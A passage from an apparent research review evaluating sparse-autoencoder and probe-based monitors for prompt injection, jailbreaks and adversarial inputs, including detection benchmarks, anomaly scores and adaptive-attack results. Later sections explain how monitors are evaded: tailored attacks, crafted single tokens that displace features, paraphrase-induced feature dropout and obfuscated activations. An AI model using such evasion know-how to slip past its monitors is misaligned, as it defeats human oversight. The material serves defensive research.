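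| Prompts classified correctly (%), dataset left out of training | Dense, layer 31 | Dense, layer 27 | SAE features, layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (instructions hidden in emails, code and tables) | 63.1 | 59.9 | 26.1 |
| LLMail (instructions hidden in emails) | 71.4 | 84.0 | 58.4 |
| InjecAgent (instructions hidden in tool responses) | 98.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 79.4 | 73.4 | 65.2 |
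| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 78.6 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 42.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |
| Five benign datasets together | 93.2 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| All 17 test sets, weighted by size | 81.8 | 82.3 | 74.5 |

The features were more accurate than the layer-31 probe on 9 of the 17 test sets, and both methods falsely flagged about 7% of benign prompts. BIPIA, the largest dataset, accounts for 5.3 points of the 7.3-point overall gap between them. The features failed mainly on two of the three sets of hidden instructions and on password extraction, and they did well on WildJailbreak.

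Fomin also checked whether the classifier relied on features that are specific to particular datasets. If w_j is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight after training without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j

A value near 1 means the weight hardly depends on any single dataset. A value below 0.5 marks the feature as a shortcut, and a negative value means its weight changed sign. By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the share for Llama from 14% to 56%.

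A dictionary does not stop a classifier from relying on accidental patterns in the data, and may make them easier to use. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's source was right 96.6% of the time with SAE features and 86.4% with dense activations from the same layer. Features have the advantage that researchers can inspect them. Smith and colleagues found that a question-mark feature separated their two sources well because only the harmless prompts contained questions. In the Anthropic data, a feature for academic formatting instructions wrongly counted as a sign of harmlessness.

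Smith and colleagues corrected such formatting differences before training either kind of classifier. Their dense probe's near-perfect score may therefore be partly due to the dictionary, though they could probably have found the differences without it. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the text on which a dense probe scored highest.

When Fomin deleted all 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features could take their place. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in performance. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and training against a classifier that guesses the source, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

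Which method was more accurate depended on the model. On Gemma-3-27B, SAE features reached 76.2% accuracy on left-out datasets, against 68.3% for activations. On Llama-3.3-70B, SAE features were slightly less accurate overall (81.2% against 83.0%) but caught every InjecAgent attack, while a dense probe at the same layer caught 28.7%. These results are exceptions to Rahman's finding, but results on single datasets vary widely. Dense probes caught anywhere from none to all of the InjecAgent attacks, depending on the model.

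### Instructions that are harmless in themselves

Fomin's results for hidden instructions are uneven, partly because it is hard to tell from an instruction's content whether it is an attack. For example, "Send me the latest invoice" is an ordinary request from the user but could be an attack if it appears on a web page the assistant has opened.

A detector that looks for suspicious content must therefore trade off missing attacks against flagging ordinary mail. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B itself to judge whether prompts contained an attack. When told to act as a security analyst, the model caught 93% of the injections but also flagged 91% of the harmless BIPIA emails. The dense probe, which reads the model's activations, caught 53% of injections from left-out datasets at a false positive rate of 3.7%. LlamaGuard, a guard model that reads only the text, caught 27% at a rate of 3.0%.

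Chat models receive text with special tags that mark each stretch as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool such as a web browser. If the model's activations encoded these tags, a detector could use them to identify the text's true source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this by putting the same passages of web text inside each kind of tag and training dense probes to identify the tag from the activations. Since only the tags differed, the probes could only learn the effect of the tags.

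They then applied these probes to real user messages from 200 conversations, but tagged the messages as tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool. The models seem to represent a text's role mainly by how it sounds, with little influence from the tag.

This also affects whether attacks succeed. In 1,000 attempts, Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command had the least user-like probe scores and 70% of the time when it had the most user-like scores.

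When a model's activations misrepresent the source of a text, a monitor can't simply read the true source from them, but it could compare the role the model perceives with the tag, which the operator knows. The monitor would flag text in a tool's output that the model treats as the user's, even if its content is innocent. Ye and colleagues leave this idea as an open question. A likely difficulty is that tool output contains a lot of text that sounds like a user, such as forum posts and emails with questions in them.

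These probes are dense, and no published test appears to show a dictionary feature that tracks the role of a text independently of its wording. The closest evidence comes from Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted a monitor to remember an injection until the agent acts on it, which may be hundreds of tokens later. A standard SAE treats each token separately. Theirs gives every feature j a running state s_j, with a learned memory coefficient m_j between 0 and 1:

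s_j(t) = m_j · s_j(t − 1) + (1 − m_j) · z_j(t)

Here z_j(t) is the feature's strength at token t. A feature with a low m_j changes with the current token, while one with a high m_j changes slowly.

The test used records of an AI agent that handled banking, travel and office tasks, and some of the material the agent read contained injected instructions. Luo and colleagues kept only attacks that had failed, so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by detecting a stolen file or an odd payment. They ran the records through Gemma-2-2B, trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the end of the untrusted text, and applied it at positions up to 350 tokens later.

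At the end of the untrusted text, standard SAE features and fast-changing features gave stronger signals than the other representations tested, including the dense activation. At later positions, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slowest-changing 1% of features retained more of the signal. Luo and colleagues plot these results but do not report the scores.

The signal may persist because the model's own activations still carry traces of the injection, rather than because the running state preserves it. Half of the running state would survive 350 tokens only if m_j were about 0.998. The highest value among the example features listed for Pythia-160M, the other model in the study, is 0.70, which halves the state every two tokens. If the values for Gemma are similar, traces of the injection in the model's activations must keep reactivating the slow features. Luo and colleagues suggest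 that both processes contribute.

The experiment also doesn't show that the features track who wrote the text. The injections came in two formats, and the comparison records contained no injections, so the probe could have learned the typical wording of an attack. To rule this out, a test would need to put the same sentence in both the user's message and a tool's output, and to include tool outputs with harmless requests meant for someone else. A feature that was active only on the sentence in the tool's output would track the role of the text, while one that was active in both places would track the wording and raise a false alarm whenever a user made a similar request.

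### Why images and text gave different results

In the image experiments, SAEgis did better than a dense baseline on unfamiliar kinds of image, whereas most comparisons on text favour dense probes. Part of the disagreement may come from the metrics. The image results depend on a threshold carried over from one kind of image to another, while Rahman and Smith and colleagues report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Fomin's exceptions in favour of features, on Gemma-3-27B and InjecAgent, also used a fixed threshold. Dense probes may rank prompts better while sparse features give scores that shift less between datasets. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because features also did worse than dense probes at a fixed threshold on Llama-3.1-8B.

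The text results are also a reason for caution about the image result. On text, an apparent advantage for sparse features shrank by more than half once Kantamneni and colleagues gave the dense probe a good way to combine tokens. SAEgis also combines information from every image token, so its advantage might shrink similarly against a dense baseline that learns which tokens matter.

The studies also used different dictionaries. SAEgis trained one for its task, and Anthropic's were trained on extra biology text. Fomin and Kantamneni and colleagues used public dictionaries made for general research. Training a dictionary on more relevant text seems to help, since Smith and colleagues closed about half the gap to the dense probe by training theirs further on chat data. Adding the detector's own training prompts to that data made no significant difference. A dictionary better suited to the task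 might narrow the gap further, but nobody has yet closed it this way on Smith and colleagues' benchmark.

The type of attack may matter more than whether the input is an image or text. An image perturbation adds similar fine texture to every kind of picture, so a detector only has to detect that texture. Most of the text benchmarks require it to recognise harmful intent, which can appear in any wording and which a model may represent with many features at once. The closest textual equivalent of a perturbed image is a jailbreak with an optimised suffix, whose gibberish activates very different features from random text. If sparse features did well on such suffixes and poorly on fluent jailbreaks, the type of attack would be the better explanation. If they did poorly on both, even with a purpose-trained dictionary, the difference between images and text would look more important. Either test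 would need the same pooling for both classifiers, and scores with and without a fixed threshold.

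## Flagging inputs as anomalies without examples of attacks

Watchlists and probes often fail on attacks or datasets that differ from the examples used to build them. An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks. It learns how the model internally represents ordinary inputs, which are plentiful, and flags any input whose representation differs too much from those. In principle, it could catch a new kind of jailbreak, but it only works as a defence if attacks look unusual and most harmless inputs do not.

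### Distance from ordinary activations

The older method fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the activations of ordinary inputs and measures how far a new activation lies from its centre. If μ is the mean of the ordinary activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together, the Mahalanobis distance is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much ordinary activations vary along it. Suppose these activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. An activation 10 units from the mean along the first direction has a distance of 1, while an activation 5 units away along the second has a distance of 5. In 2018, Lee and colleagues fitted one such distribution to each class of an image classifier and used the distance to detect unfamiliar and adversarial images.

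The method has two drawbacks for language models. With 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million separate entries to estimate. The method also produces a single number, which doesn't show what is unusual about the input.

### What a dictionary can measure

A sparse dictionary offers other signs that an input is unusual. The input may activate more features than ordinary inputs do, or features that ordinary inputs rarely activate. The reconstruction error may also be higher, because the dictionary was trained to reconstruct ordinary activations.

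The number of active features per token is informative only with designs that let it vary, such as ReLU, because a TopK dictionary fixes it. Two related counts vary even with TopK. The first is the number of distinct features active across a whole prompt. If k = 64, ten tokens can share the same 64 features or activate up to 640 different ones. The second is the number of active features that never appeared in the monitor's training data.

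The energy score of Suresh and colleagues combines all three signals:

E = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

As before, s is the median training error and pᵢ the share of training examples that activate feature i. The form of the sum follows from a simple probability model. Suppose each feature is active with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The probability P of a particular pattern is then the product of pᵢ for every active feature and 1 − pᵢ for every inactive one, and its negative logarithm is

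−log P = Σ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ) + constant, summing over the active features

The constant is the same for every input, so the sum measures how improbable the pattern is. The energy score also multiplies each term by the feature's strength.

In an invented example, a dictionary has s = 10 and three features. Half of the training examples activate feature A, a tenth activate B, and one in a thousand activates C. The features' weights are log 1 = 0, log 9 = 2.20 and log 999 = 6.91.

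| | Ordinary input | Input with a rare feature | Ordinary input, B very strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Strengths of A, B and C | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 2, 4, 0 |
| Error term | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Sum over features | 2.2 | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| Energy score | 3.2 | 7.2 | 9.8 |

The rare feature raises the score far more than the 50% increase in reconstruction error does. But the last input, which activates no rare features, scores highest because it is a strong example of a fairly common concept. The score also treats features as independent, so two features that each appear in a tenth of the examples add the same amount whether they usually occur together or never do.

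### Typos, Shakespeare and exam questions

Suresh and colleagues first tested these signals on a model for which they knew what inputs would be unfamiliar. They trained a 25-million-parameter GPT-2 on TinyStories, simple stories written by GPT-4 and therefore almost free of typos. The model read one character at a time, so a misspelling could not change how the text split into tokens. They introduced typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing letters with ones from nearby keys or changing capitalisation. When every word contained a typo, the text activated nearly 30% more distinct features in layer 6 than the clean version.

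The energy score separated misspelled from clean stories about as well as Mahalanobis distance when typos were common, and somewhat better when they were rarer. Entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, did worse.

| AUROC | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Suresh and colleagues turned the score into a detector by setting a threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean for clean text. At two standard deviations, the detector flagged 99.8% of the stories with 80% typos and 2.3% of the clean ones. They note that the best threshold depends on the kind and amount of change, which an operator can't know in advance for an unknown attack.

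In another test, Suresh and colleagues gave the same toy model Shakespeare and some more recent poetry. The mean energy was 527.9 for the training stories, 558.0 for the more recent poetry, 568.7 for stories with typos in half the words, and 600.4 for Shakespeare. Correctly spelled Shakespeare therefore scored as more anomalous than badly misspelled stories. They present this as a success because the score reflects differences in style, but in a security monitor, flagging Shakespeare would be a false alarm.

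The effect is weaker in a model trained on much of the internet. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding typos to 80% of the words in the stories raised the mean energy from 771.8 to 858.9, and the scores of clean and misspelled text overlapped more. Part of any rise in the feature count may also come from how Llama splits words into tokens. A misspelled word often splits into more tokens, which gives features more places to activate.

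Harmless inputs can still be worth flagging if the model handles them badly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano's from 91.3% to 86.5%. The losses were smaller on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that models may have memorised. There, typos in 75% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%, while the number of active features rose by about 10%.

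### Successful and failed jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues also ran 9,938 prompts from the WildJailbreak collection on Llama 3.1 8B. Another model graded the replies, and 4,571 of the prompts counted as successful jailbreaks. The researchers compared the features active on each prompt's last token at layer 19. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average and failed ones 5.3. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers chose these features for their correlation with success, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall.

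These experiments do not show that the features can tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, because every prompt in the comparison was a jailbreak. Suresh and colleagues say that comparing benign and adversarial prompts was not their aim. Separating successful jailbreaks from failed ones also proved hard. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the examples it treats as normal, used the count of extra features to correctly classify 67.4% of the successful jailbreaks and 68.0% of the failed ones. The extra features may also reflect the requests themselves. A model is more likely to answer a mild request set in an elaborate story than a blunt and dangerous one, and the two would activate different features whether or not the model answered.

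The researchers then trained small additions to Llama's earlier layers so that successful jailbreaks produced the average feature strengths of failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%. MMLU accuracy barely changed, and the model refused 3.0% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, down from 3.5%. This is a strong result for a defence, but it is little evidence of whether successful jailbreaks have unusual activations, because pushing activations towards those of prompts that the model refuses should produce refusals either way.

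A similar experiment with speech transcripts supports this reading. Suresh and colleagues trained Llama to represent error-filled transcripts the way it represents the clean originals. Its accuracy on questions about the error-filled transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but its accuracy on the clean ones also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%. Removing anomalous features should have closed the gap between the two, but the gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6.

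The energy score was more clearly useful for choosing training data. When the toy model was trained to handle misspelled text, examples above the 70th percentile of energy gave a final loss over 3% lower than the tenth of examples with the lowest energy.

### Does an attack raise the reconstruction error?

Suresh and colleagues report that unusual text often has a higher reconstruction error and more active features. But *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, the paper that introduced SAEgis, reports that reconstruction error, when tried as an anomaly score, differed negligibly between clean and attacked images. The paper omits this score from its comparison and gives no figures for it.

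The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the energy results are weak evidence about reconstruction error. In the formula as written, the error term equals 1 for an example with the median error, while the average energy of the training stories was 527.9. Unless a few examples had enormous errors, nearly all of that energy came from the features. The features probably also account for most of the rise of about 41 when half the words had typos, since the error term could explain it only if the average error had grown by about 41 times the median. Suresh and colleagues don't report a separate detection rate for the error.

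The difference between the dictionaries makes the image result more surprising. SAEgis uses a TopK dictionary limited to 64 features per token, so the reconstruction error would rise if an attacked image needed more. The error did not rise, which suggests that attacked images activate different features from clean ones rather than more features. That fits the success of the SAEgis watchlist and the CLIP experiments in which most attacks survived reconstruction. It also fits how the attacks work. M-Attack and FOA-Attack change an image until its representation resembles that of a chosen target image, and a dictionary trained on ordinary images can reconstruct that kind of representation. Typos did not move the representation toward a familiar target, because the model in that experiment had never seen typos.

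An anomaly score based only on the size of the error also misses inputs that change the error's direction but not its size. The Anthropic classifiers that performed well using the whole error vector had labelled examples from which to learn which directions mattered.

Reconstruction error seems to work better when the autoencoder can rebuild only a narrow range of inputs. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a small autoencoder only on safe inputs. The autoencoder rebuilds a representation chosen to reflect safety, rather than the full activation, and a high error flags the input as an attack. SAEgis's dictionary was trained on 500,000 varied samples and can rebuild a much wider range of inputs. But a narrower autoencoder will also poorly rebuild more harmless inputs that were not in its training data.

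### Features compared with raw activations

Two studies compare anomaly scores from a dictionary with scores from raw activations, and both find little difference between the best of each.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned one group of names and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with the first group of names, then tested whether the detectors flagged the faulty behaviour on harder questions with new names. For Llama 3.1 8B, counting features that were never active in the training data gave an average AUROC of 0.737. Mahalanobis distance on raw activations gave 0.741, and the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an activation is relative to its neighbours, gave 0.762.

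Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the feature count and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99, so the dictionary seems to have captured much the same differences. Both methods were almost perfect on addition. On judging sentiment, Llama had clearly learned the faulty behaviour, but the average AUROC across detectors was only 0.53. The dictionary was trained on the original model rather than the retrained one, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The anomalies were also changes in behaviour triggered by a name, not attacks.

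Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested harmful content and jailbreaks on six models. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on about 206,000 safe responses per model. Their simpler method, FreqMask-KM, groups these responses into 50 to 200 clusters by their features. It scores a new response by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre, counting only the features that are most often active in the safe data. Their other method, LearnedMask-LoRA, fits a slightly adjusted dictionary to each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as the score. The averages for the five larger models are:

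| Detector | Input | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | SAE features | 0.904 | 47% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | SAE features | 0.909 | 62% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Raw activations | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | Raw activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Dense probe trained on unsafe examples | Raw activations | 0.986 | 94% |

The Gaussian mixture, which models ordinary activations as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, does practically as well as the best dictionary method. A dictionary helps much more when the score is cruder, such as plain distance to a cluster centre, where using SAE features instead of activations raised AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806.

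Chen and colleagues argue that detection works because similar inputs share a small set of active features. If so, choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster should work best, but in their own experiments it lowered AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790.

All these scores come from the last token of the model's response, so the detector can't stop an attack before the model has answered. The safe data include refusals of jailbreak prompts, so its scores on jailbreaks may partly reflect whether the model refused.

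### Novel is not the same as malicious

Chen and colleagues also tested on two harmless datasets that were not in the training data, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help. They set each model's threshold so that 5% of familiar safe responses exceeded it. They then repeated the test after adjusting FreqMask-KM with 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones.

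| Responses flagged (%) | Unsafe, before adjustment | New but harmless, before | Unsafe, after adjustment | New but harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.0 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 0.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 5.1 | 73.0 | 84.0 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 13.7 | 15.5 | 91.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 83.2 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29.5 | 12.3 | 77.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.1 | 2.6 |

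Before the adjustment, the detector flagged a larger share of the new harmless responses than of the unsafe ones on five of the six models. Its recall here is far below the 47% average in the main comparison, probably because the main comparison weights three collections of unsafe examples equally, while this one pools them.

The adjustment works because unsafe responses and new harmless ones fall into different clusters. On every model, two to nine clusters contain half of the unsafe responses, and at most three contain half of the new harmless ones, with no overlap between the two groups of clusters. The method rescales the score s within each cluster c to a_c·s + b_c, which lowers scores in clusters where harmless examples are concentrated and raises them in clusters where unsafe ones are.

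This uses labels efficiently, but it requires examples of attacks. One per cent of the unsafe collection is about 3,100 examples. The harmless examples used for the adjustment came from the same two collections as the test examples, so the results don't show how the detector would treat a third kind of unfamiliar input. Chen and colleagues advise against using such detectors on their own.

An anomaly score may be more useful alongside a classifier trained on known attacks. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on a deliberately restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from it, including jailbreaks and deception about tool use. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, raised average recall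 from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. They suggest addressing false alarms by adding harmless anomalies to the training data, but a developer can add only those that have already been found.

More training data won't help with attacks that look ordinary. *AegisUI* (2026) gives an example from outside neural networks. An unsupervised anomaly detector checked interface descriptions generated by AI agents, and it missed attacks that changed only one or two button labels because their measurements stayed within the normal range. A fluent injected instruction poses the same problem. "Send me the latest invoice" activates common features for requests, documents and payments, so its energy score should be low. Only the combination of request and source is unusual, and a score that adds up features one by one can't detect it.

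One possible remedy is to learn a separate baseline for each source of text. Suppose a feature for requests to the assistant is active in 30% of all training examples but only 1% of web pages and other tool outputs. Its weight in the energy score would be log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 with a single baseline and log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 with a baseline for tool outputs. The remedy would work only if the feature distinguished requests to the assistant from the many requests people email one another. Neither Suresh and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested it.

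## Detection when the attacker knows the detector

Nearly all the detection results so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, so they may overstate how well the detectors would work against an adaptive attacker. Earlier work on adversarial examples exposed the same problem. Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found ways to evade all ten. Many of the detectors failed even against attacks that did not take them into account.

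### Existing attacks and adaptive ones

The same thing has happened with defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, with attacks tailored to each one. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two mark or repeat the trusted instructions in the prompt. Ready-made injections from a benchmark succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but tailored injections succeeded more than 95% of the time.

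In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) call an attack adaptive only if the attacker used the output of the detector, or of a similar one, to build or select it. Rewording a jailbreak after the model refuses doesn't count, because that adapts the attack to the model, not the detector.

A detector that does well on old attacks can fail even on attacks that are merely new. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained dense probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on publicly known jailbreaks and on new prompts in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had embedded each request in a story.

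| Attacks missed (%) | Known jailbreaks | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probe selected for further tests | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Probe designed by an automated search | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Linear probe averaged over all tokens | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.7 | 20.7 |

Kramár and colleagues call the stories "adaptive red teaming", but Gemini wrote them without feedback from the probes, which a stricter definition of "adaptive" would require. An attacker who had used the probes' scores might have done better still. Google has since deployed probes of this kind, though Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

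How far an attacker can adapt depends on what the attacker can see:

| The attacker can see | How the attacker can test an input |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, the dictionary and the detector | On an exact private copy |
| The model's weights and the detection method, but not the detector itself | On a substitute detector |
| The detector's scores | By sending queries, each of which shows whether a change helped |
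| Only whether an input raised an alarm | By sending queries, each of which gives a yes or no |
| Only the model's replies | Not at all, as far as the detector is concerned |

Many SAE-based detectors use an open model and a public dictionary, so their operators can keep only the watchlist or the classifier secret. An attacker could train a substitute for either on similar data.

### Robust detection implies robust classification

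Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting a perturbed image is not much easier than classifying it correctly, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each image within distance ε of x. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

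Anyone who has such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2. Given an image x̂ that an attacker may have perturbed, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
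3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. Any image x′ that the search considers is within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust on x at distance ε, so it either rejects x′ or labels it correctly, which means the search can't return a wrong label. The search always finds an input the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x̂. The new classifier therefore correctly classifies every perturbation of x of size up to ε/2.

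Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver expects 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The search in the second step is far too slow to run on a deep network, so the classifier is impractical. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, yet the resulting models still fail on many new attacked images. Nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr therefore argues that claims of strong robust detection deserve as much suspicion as claims of a breakthrough in robust classification.

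To apply this test to published detectors, Tramèr added up each detector's false positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate, which gives an upper limit on the total error. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% for perturbations of size 4, which implies a classifier with at least 56% accuracy at size 2. The best known classifier reached 10% at that size. Lee and colleagues' 2018 Mahalanobis-distance detector implied 81% accuracy where the best classifier reached 59%. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers much more accurate than the best available, mainly because most of their designers had tested only fixed attacks. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors.

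Letting a model reject inputs can still help somewhat, as the factor of two in the distance shows. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) assumes that rejecting an image is a less serious error the more an attacker has changed it, and under that assumption its defence outperformed earlier ones against strong adaptive attacks. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) uses Tramèr's result to show that rejection reduces the data needed for robust learning when the model can also learn from the unlabelled test inputs.

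### What carries over to features and text

Tramèr's theorem depends only on which inputs a detector accepts and what labels it gives them, so it also applies to detectors that read features instead of pixels. It covers both a watchlist attached to an image classifier and a dense probe.

The theorem requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The number of token insertions, deletions and replacements between two texts obeys it, so the theorem can cover attacks that change at most, say, ten tokens. The size of a printed patch, like the one in the robot-control experiments, doesn't obey it, because two small patches in opposite corners of an image add up to a change that only a huge single patch could cover.

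The theorem is also useful only if every input within distance ε has the same correct answer. This assumption is reasonable for faint changes to an image, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Many jailbreaks and injections are not small changes to a harmless text. A monitor that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless is already a classifier, so Tramèr's construction adds nothing. For text, the theorem is a reason to distrust strong claims based on fixed attacks, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker can change what a monitor reads.

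### How much one token changes the features

Aaron Li, Srinivas and colleagues measured this for SAE features in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 131,000 features, and Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000. The texts were 5 to 30 tokens long and came from four datasets: harmful requests, news headlines, sentences with positive or negative sentiment, and passages about the arts and sciences.

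In each trial, the researchers replaced or added a single token and calculated the share of the most active features that were the same before and after. They also recorded whether the change switched chosen individual features on or off. As a baseline, they had a language model replace one word with a synonym.

| Change to the text | Overlap with the original features | Effect on individually chosen features |
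|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 66–73% | None switched |
| One token chosen to alter the features | About 20–30% | More than 60% could be switched, and about 90% when the aim was to turn them off |

If a text has 100 active features, changing a token to a synonym leaves about 70 of them active, while changing it to a crafted token leaves 20 to 30. Crafted tokens could also nearly double the overlap with the features of an unrelated text. They consistently failed only at activating the features that were least active on the original text, probably because many of these never activate on any input. The overlap figures are averages over every position where a token could change, so an attacker who chose the best position could probably shift the overlap more.

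The features changed far more than the model's overall representation. Li, Srinivas and colleagues trained dense probes to recognise one concept in each dataset, such as whether a request was harmful. After the crafted changes, the share of texts on which the probes missed the concept rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 points for harmful requests.

The changes targeted the features and not the probes, so this result doesn't show that dense probes are robust to attack. The comparison is also uneven, because a probe gives one yes-or-no answer while the overlap depends on the whole list of features. The study did not test a classifier trained on the features, which might still have recognised a harmful request from the 20 or 30 that remained. It did not test a watchlist either. Its trials on individual features targeted one at a time, while SAEgis counts activity across 256.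 The low overlap suggests that one token can displace many features at once, but not that it can displace every feature on a particular list.

The position a detector reads probably matters too. Li, Srinivas and colleagues read the features at the end of the text, after a short added phrase. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that dense probes are also fragile when they read a single position. About three ordinary typos in a message, not chosen to fool the detector, lowered a prompt-injection probe's recall by 12 percentage points at a 1% false positive rate. Combining several positions limited the loss to 0.5 points when the typos were close together and about 3.8 points when they were spread out.

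### Why features drop out

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for dictionaries that use TopK, like the one for Llama. A feature that barely makes the top k can disappear after a tiny change. Suppose k is 2 and the three highest scores are 5.00, 2.10 and 2.05. If rewording the text lowers the second score by 0.03 and raises the third by 0.03, the third feature replaces the second in the top k, although the activation has hardly changed. The Gemma dictionaries give each feature its own threshold instead, but a feature close to its threshold could disappear in the same way.

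In a dictionary for GPT-2, Huang and colleagues found that paraphrasing a text removed 94% of the active features closest to the cutoff and 0.6% of those furthest from it. Rarely active features were the most fragile. As k rose from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature survived a paraphrase fell from 65% to 50%, while reconstruction became more accurate. Dictionary size made little difference. A training method that keeps features ranked above their closest competitors raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.8 percentage points.

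Rewording a text can make anomaly scores unreliable. The energy score, for example, gives the most weight to rare features, which are the most likely to vanish when an attacker or anyone else rewords the text. Raising k to reduce the reconstruction error makes the problem worse.

### Whether evasion weakens the attack

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attacks optimised against monitors of internal activations, including SAE-based ones, can greatly reduce detection.

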